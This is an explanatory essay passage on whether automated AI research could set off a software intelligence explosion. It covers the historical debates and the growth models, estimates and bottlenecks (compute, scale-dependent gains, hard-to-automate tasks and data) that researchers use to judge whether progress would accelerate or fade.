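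Yudkowsky's answer to the theorem is convincing. "All possible problems" includes worlds without patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads again. The real world is full of patterns, and some minds exploit many more of them than others. Humans can work on the Moon, even though evolution never prepared them for it. An argument that ruled out machines much more capable than humans would also seem to rule out humans much more capable than chimpanzees.

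Chollet's better argument concerns society, and it targets the weakness in Good's third step. He wrote that no individual could build an AI because civilisation does it, with billions of brains, books and computers accumulated over centuries. On this view, one superhuman machine would be another contributor. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. People owe much of their power over the world to techne.

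Yudkowsky replied by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had learned. A single system can therefore surpass the accumulated work of a civilisation, at least in one domain. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. AI research is partly like Go, since a program can often test whether a change to some code makes it run faster, but much of science is not.

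A more direct reply is that there would be many such machines. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as they do now. The leading companies employ thousands. The artificial research community would therefore be much larger than the existing human one, and it would start with all the knowledge that the human one has published.

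Chollet thought that civilisation had been in a loop of self-improvement for centuries and had made only linear progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, without developing that explanation. He also pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, which appeared to contradict Chollet's general claim about self-improving systems.

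Chollet went too far when he claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to share the same computers. He guessed that progress might speed up only fifty-fold, since they would have to wait for experiments. Even if that figure is wrong, it is hard to believe that faster thinking would make no difference. Chan and colleagues make the reverse argument that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked at a tenth of the speed. Research labour therefore matters now, but it doesn't follow that ten times more would speed up progress by as much, because extra researchers get in one another's way and compete for the same chips.

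### One machine or a whole economy?

In a debate with Yudkowsky that began in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress would be dispersed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They used "foom" to mean a fast, local jump in one AI's ability. Yudkowsky explained that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, reproduces the passage.

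Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using each tool to improve the others. It would keep the results to itself until it was productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought a similar idea had already been tested. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an astonished audience. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small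 ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that the important variable was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to compete. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's team got better screens and keyboards, but the same brains did the designing, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the designer.

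That is a real difference, but it doesn't remove the need for thousands of small insights, which large numbers of AI workers might supply. A company that ran a million of them would have a large community of tool builders in-house and could keep their discoveries private. It would still lack the outside users who find out what a tool is good for, although when the product is a better AI researcher, the most important user is the company itself.

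In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a lone machine more completely. They think every earlier leap in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that nobody inside them understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts, for example, had no idea of their effect on the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

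Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which single reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, produced something like an argument between several points of view before answering. When the experimenters amplified this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The models had developed the style from being rewarded for correct answers, without being trained to use it.

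These results are a good reason to expect AI progress to involve many interacting agents, but they have little bearing on its speed. A company with a million cooperating agents is a society, and it might improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky had already told Chollet that it matters little whether the system is one agent or a hundred, provided it pursues goals coherently. The distinction does affect who ends up with the power. A local explosion could leave one company far ahead of the rest, while a dispersed one would give rivals, customers and governments more chance to respond. Evans and colleagues therefore want institutions in which AI systems check one another, as courts and auditors do.

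### Returns on reinvested thinking

By 2013 Yudkowsky had decided that the disagreement was about quantities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI would gain by working to improve its own thinking. It could work on faster chips, more chips or better algorithms, and then use its improved mind to do the same again.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k but no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of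 a second, 1,200 times as fast. This example illustrates Ord's point about generation time, and it shows that a tiny change in the return or the delay can turn a controllable process into a catastrophe.

If k for intelligence is well below 1, the result is a fizzle. Yudkowsky's example is a world where returns are logarithmic, so that ten times the effort adds only a fixed amount. If an AI invests 1,000 units of thought, it gains 3. It then reinvests the gain, and 1,003 units yield 3.0013. Another round adds almost nothing. In this world, machines as clever as von Neumann might exist but cost more to run than they are worth.

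If k is slightly above 1, which Yudkowsky takes to be Hanson's view, the whole economy speeds up together and no single AI contributes more than a small part. Hanson's own models still have the world economy doubling in between a month and a year, compared with a couple of decades now. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the change would be concentrated in one place.

Yudkowsky expected k to be far above 1. He argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, so better brains cannot be exponentially hard to make. He also argued that all past economic growth came from people who could not reinvest their profits in larger or faster brains. Both arguments are suggestive, but evolution worked on brains, not software. Yudkowsky also called his own summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". He presented the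 size of the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it assumes and say which historical facts would refute it.

Researchers have since narrowed the problem to something they can try to measure. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces AI systems that enlarge it further. This resembles Chalmers's version of the argument that does without a measure of intelligence, with AI research as the ability that amplifies itself. It also offers a reply to Chollet and Hanson, who saw nothing new in tools that improve tools. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but engineers remained scarce. As AI systems take over more of the work, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the research that leads to the next one. How much the research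 accelerates depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

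## When does automated AI research speed itself up, and when does it fade?

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation to explain growth in whole economies. In it, a larger research workforce speeds up progress, while the difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Most analyses of a software intelligence explosion now start from this equation.

### The growth equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

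dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how much A rises per month, R is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per month. If λ is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much (2^0.75), because some of them duplicate each other's work. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

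The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls fishing out. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β were 0, the same team could raise efficiency by the same percentage every month forever. If β is 0.5, the team's monthly percentage gain halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from web data, an improvement that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat.

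Thorstad's examples of falling productivity in drug and chip research show the same effect. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found it in many fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), so steady growth needs a growing research effort.

In this equation, the growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, r.

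Computer chips show that r can be high even where ideas are getting much harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to keep chips improving rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. That figure is somewhat too high because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's measure of effort includes equipment as well as people.

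### Putting AI systems in place of people

Now suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research, and that the number of chips stays fixed. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the growth rate, and folding the constants into c, gives

growth rate = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and when r is above 1, the larger workforce achieves the next doubling in less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

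Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes 6 months and β is 0.5.

| Doubling | λ = 0.75 (r = 1.5): length in months | Total months | λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7): length in months | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.0 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
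| 3rd | 4.2 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.0 |
| 4th | 3.6 | 18.9 | 8.2 | 28.2 |
| 8th | 1.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 71.0 |
| 12th | 0.9 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 135.9 |

With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 / (1 − 0.841), or about 38 months, which is a finite-time singularity. With r at 0.7, efficiency never stops rising, but twelve doublings take more than eleven years.

After one year, the two cases would still be hard to tell apart with today's measurements, with efficiency at 4.6 times its starting level in the faster case and 3.7 times in the slower one. By month 28, it is about 256 times the starting level in the faster case and 16 times in the slower one.

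The infinity at month 38 comes partly from treating research as continuous, with every small improvement immediately helping to produce the next. By the twelfth doubling, AI researchers would have less than four weeks to double efficiency again. Ord thinks a powerful feedback loop would normally produce growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because generation times are unlikely to shrink towards zero. The difference might matter little to anyone living through it, since the first eight or ten doublings would be much the same in both cases.

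Ord also points out that this models a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more effective than increasing their numbers.

### How researchers estimate r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson assumed full automation, asked whether the returns to software research would be high enough for progress to accelerate, and argued that an explosion was possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that Eth and Davidson's reading of the historical record also implies that software progress would not sustain itself without AI researchers. These findings are compatible because progress accelerates under a fixed human workforce only if β is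 below 0, but under a workforce that grows with efficiency, β only has to be below λ.

The most detailed attempt to estimate r is *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. For each field, they compared the number of papers published each year, a stand-in for research effort, with existing estimates of how fast the software had become more efficient.

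Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 percent credible interval (the range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, if the model is right) runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two fields, the intervals start at 0.73 and 0.38.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision research, and a count of language papers leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it made up roughly two thirds of the research budget, assuming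 that a company spends its money where it is most useful. Combined research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

This method misses ideas that OpenAI took from outside, including from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Counting that outside effort would lower the estimated growth in effort and so raise the estimate of r. The output estimate is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that software progress was steady. The arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

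A more basic problem, Chan and colleagues point out, is that the estimates measure how much less compute it takes to *train* a model of a given quality, while the size of an artificial workforce depends on how much compute it takes to *run* one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both. The historical estimates may also be too high, because companies were buying many more chips throughout the period and some improvements work well only in very large models. They may instead be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for agents.

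Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their estimates settle little. If experiments need chips as well as researchers, and the chips don't multiply, adding AI labour raises only about a third of the total research input. Dividing their central estimates by three to account for this brings all of them below the threshold of 1. We therefore can't tell from the historical record which side of the threshold AI research is on, and more statistics of the same kind are unlikely to help much. Ho and Whitfill instead propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

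They also doubt that Jones's equation holds for such rapid growth. The equation describes economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments can't start until others have finished.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

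In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The central calculation is short enough to check by hand:

1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39.
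2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
3. The growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the pace from software improvements alone. Nine doublings, rounding up, take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

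At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The projection assumes that AI systems do all the research, that r stays constant, and that neither compute nor data limits progress. It also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. This is reasonable when the improvement is a cheaper way to run the same model, but Chan and colleagues admit that it is questionable when the improvement is a more capable model. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits, and they don't know how far away those limits are.

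The value of λ is the weakest part of the calculation. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply monthly progress by 2.6, which means each researcher would achieve more as the number grew, even if they got in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli both take λ to be at most 1. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at about 1.39 but λ is 0.75, then β is about 0.54, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months instead of 17. It also requires algorithmic efficiency to rise roughly 60,000-fold instead of 360-fold, so progress is more likely to hit a limit first.

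Another simplification makes the projection too cautious. It starts from today's pace and so leaves out the immediate speed-up from replacing a few thousand human researchers with the equivalent of millions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat that initial speed-up as one of the main influences on the outcome, along with r and the distance to the limits of software. They drew values for all of these from ranges they considered plausible and ran the model many times. In about 60 percent of runs, AI systems made more than three years of AI progress in less than one year.

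Davidson and Houlden measure the "years" of progress in this result by effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and has been growing about tenfold a year. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold increase. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have taken about six years to produce that increase at its recent pace.

Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase. Using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also outperform the top human expert by more than that expert outperforms a typical one. No one can test this conversion yet, so it shouldn't carry much weight. But even three years of progress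 in one year would be much faster than anything in the field's history.

### Adding up the feedback loops

So far the calculations have assumed that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues have a more general method, based on *elasticities*, that works when people still do some of it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same.

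The basic model has two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms directly affect how hard it is to find further improvements. In the other, called the core loop, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which finds improvements faster. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If the two loops' strengths add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

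The worked cases from the table fit this scheme. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of the direct loop is 1 − β, or 0.5. In the core loop, a 1 percent rise in efficiency gives 1 percent more AI researchers, who make λ percent more improvements.

| | Direct loop | Core loop | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 1.25 | Acceleration |
| λ = 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.35 = 0.35 | 0.85 | Fading |

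If people still do part of the work, a 1 percent rise in efficiency might increase total research effort by only half a percent. With λ at 0.75, the core loop then falls to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the total to 0.875, so progress fades. If research effort rises by 0.8 percent instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The threshold in this example is a rise in research effort of two thirds of a percent.

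This method only requires measuring how much faster research goes when the AI gets slightly better, not a complete theory of how people, machines and experiments combine to produce discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from current data and found a value below the threshold but rising. They also show how to add feedback loops that run through the wider economy, such as AI companies earning more money and buying more chips.

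Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a very similar condition by a different route. He defines a "reproduction number" for AI research as the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only the part of the boost that survives testing and makes it into the next model counts. The threshold is 1, as it is for k in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction example.

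In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. Slow progress isn't good evidence against it either, because the early stages of a self-amplifying process can look ordinary, as in the first year of the table above.

Companies also learn from each other, which can push a whole industry over the threshold before any one company crosses it. For example, two similar companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and a further 0.4 from copying the other's. Progress would fade in either company alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. A study of one company at a time could miss this.

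### Spurts that run out

Elasticities can change as AI improves, so crossing the threshold once doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much more useful for some parts of AI research than for others, which they think is likely to produce *growth spurts*.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it to 50.5. The total never falls below 50, however much AI improves that process, so the overall gain is at most twofold. Progress speeds up sharply and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process as well.

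A spurt can also end because a particular kind of improvement has a limit. Engineers write programs called kernels that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, no engineer or AI system can make it more than twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

Early bursts of acceleration are most likely where results are easy to check. An AI agent can tell within minutes whether a new kernel runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design works at full scale may take an expensive training run. An early burst is therefore weak evidence of sustained acceleration, since the gains that are quickest to verify may also run out first. Acceleration can also fade in Burtsev's model, where the reproduction number can fall back below 1 as ideas get harder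 to find, although a scientific breakthrough could open new areas of research and start the process again.

### Faster at AI research, but at what else?

The core loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at a much steadier pace.

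Automated AI research could speed up progress on narrow tasks without doing the same for broad abilities. Computers can practise on tasks with answers that are quick to check, and they already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Broad abilities may depend on data that is slow to collect. A company might then have an AI system that redesigns its own training code every week but is not much better at running a hospital. The narrow tasks would still cover a lot, since much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check.

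The separation may not last, however. A system that is good only at improving algorithms could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, and a model trained that way might quickly learn skills for which data is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. That seems right, but a narrow acceleration would also speed up the search for discoveries like this one, which would broaden it.

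### Why full automation is not the threshold

Full automation of AI research is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explosion, though people often treat it as the starting point. When λ is 0.35 in the table, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. An explosion can also start while people are still doing some of the work, because the loops can already add up to more than 1.

Tadepalli gives the clearest account of how an explosion could happen without full automation. He divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and distinguishes AI's *capability*, the share of tasks it can do at all, from its *efficiency*, how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. In his model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

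An explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks people do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more and more tasks, and the artificial workforce never grows. But if the human share keeps shrinking, human researchers can concentrate on the tasks that are left. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, researchers who do a tenth of them can support ten times as much research as when they did them all, and those who do a hundredth can support a hundred times as much. Human labor always limits the pace of research, but that limit can rise fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

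Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency improvements, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. He estimates the capability return from growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, along with data on how long research tasks take people. His estimate is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, his estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

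That 49 percent covers only whether AI labour can take over from human labour. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't test whether a shortage of either would stop the process. The more useful result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. How efficiently AI systems run may matter more for an explosion than what they can newly do, although new capabilities get most of the public attention. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

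## What could hold the feedback loop back?

The calculations so far mostly assume that more AI researchers produce more research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and data and time to train models, and some of their work may be hard to automate. Any of these limits would add to the slowdown from diminishing returns, which r already measures.

### Compute for experiments

By definition, a software intelligence explosion happens without extra chips, so a million AI researchers would have to test their ideas on the hardware that a few thousand people use today. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this limit is the best objection to such an explosion.

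How much the shortage matters depends on whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week. If every idea needs a full experiment, labour and compute are complements, and a thousand times as many researchers would still get only 100 results a week. But the extra researchers might spot bad ideas in advance or design tests that need a tenth of the computing. Labour would then substitute for compute, and progress would speed up on the same chips.

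Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company uses about σ percent more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for the pace of research, with equal weight on each input, is

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

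where K is compute and L is labour. Both start at 1, and in the table only labour grows.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |

Estimates of the substitution parameter ρ for labour and machinery in the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and one estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution, σ, at about 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make progress only about six times as fast as it is today.

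Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then analysed the data in two ways:

- **Counting raw compute**, they found a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.
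- **Counting experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs**, they found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw computing became much cheaper, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive. When computing is measured in full-sized experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it even as its relative price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

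A lot depends on which version is right. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only r above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, compute's share of the research budget lowers the effective r, which is how Ho and Whitfill arrived at their threefold reduction. If σ is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI.

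Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes, in effect, that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

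Forethought gives several reasons to expect compute to be less of a bottleneck than the economic estimates imply. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also cover the effect of adding workers but not of making workers smarter. Finally, AI researchers often learn from small models, while a factory can't test a washing machine by building one a thousandth of the size.

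The last point is the most important. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If those experiments are informative enough, labour and experiments double together, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1, even if the two are complements. But as Chan and colleagues point out, efficiency doesn't help if researchers need experiments near the size of the latest model, because it improves the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion.

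Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would do little to slow the early stages. By its own formula, though, the two ends of that range already give results that differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour, as the table shows. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone raises effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. This is one researcher's tentative judgement, but it shows that even a leading defender of the idea doesn't treat the compute problem as solved.

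### Gains that appear only at large scale

The argument that algorithmic progress never slowed depends on how people measure it. The usual estimate is that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models without well-known improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM, made small models only about eight times as efficient. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100 times.

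Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it kept growing. If that trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and this benefit also grows with scale. Together, the two changes make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

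Some of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may be one old invention that yields larger gains as companies buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Such a model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of any size. If a company trained a series of these models with ever more compute, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary Transformers.

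This creates two problems for a software intelligence explosion. First, the gains that came from growing compute would stop when compute stopped growing, so historical estimates of r are probably too high. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example that progress might have been half as fast with training compute held constant, which would halve r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then become 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold. Second, an invention that pays off mainly at large scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers without the chips for large tests might discard it.

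The study has serious limits. Its largest networks had 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. It also doesn't imply that progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Companies already train at enormous scale, so they would immediately get the full benefit of a new invention as good as the Transformer.

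### Tasks that resist automation

The slowest steps in a process limit its overall speed if none of them can be skipped. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people and AI share. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant while the other 10 days stay the same. The project now takes 10 days, so it is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI at the 90 percent can make it faster. If AI were only a hundred times as fast at its share, the project would still take just 10.9 days.

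| Share of the work that stays at human speed | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 95% automation also doubles it, as does going from 95% to 97.5%. The limit on the speed-up therefore rises steeply as automation nears 100%, and a company could automate most of its research without a dramatic speed-up and then see one when AI learned the last few tasks.

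Real research is more flexible than Amdahl's law, which assumes that the steps come in fixed proportions. If good human judgement about which experiment to run is scarce, a company can use less of it and run more experiments. Tadepalli allows for some of this by setting the elasticity of substitution between *tasks* at 0.61. With 10 percent of tasks left to people, this modest flexibility raises the ceiling in his formula from 10 to about 370 times the research that people could do alone. Reaching that ceiling would take an enormous supply of AI labour.

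This ceiling rises only while the human share shrinks. If the share stops shrinking at, say, 5 percent, because AI systems never acquire what Cunningham and colleagues call "taste", acceleration eventually stops. Nobody knows which tasks would be the last to be automated. Chan and colleagues found only indirect evidence on the question, from a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the remaining bottlenecks.

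### Data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Companies have therefore begun to pay for better data. OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for its AI. But human experts can't easily demonstrate how to do something better than any human can.

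In some fields, answers can be checked automatically, so a model can get around the data bottleneck by learning from its own successful attempts. The same method works in artificial environments with built-in rewards. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, gives the example of a Pokémon game, in which an AI could play billions of rounds and learn what raises its score. DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours.

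How far models can improve through practice outside games, mathematics and code depends on how quickly and cheaply their answers can be checked. Much of AI research suits this kind of training because many tests are quick. Biology suits it less because cell cultures take time to grow and the results are noisy. Fields such as law and management fall in between, since a model can write its own practice problems but no program can reliably mark the answers.

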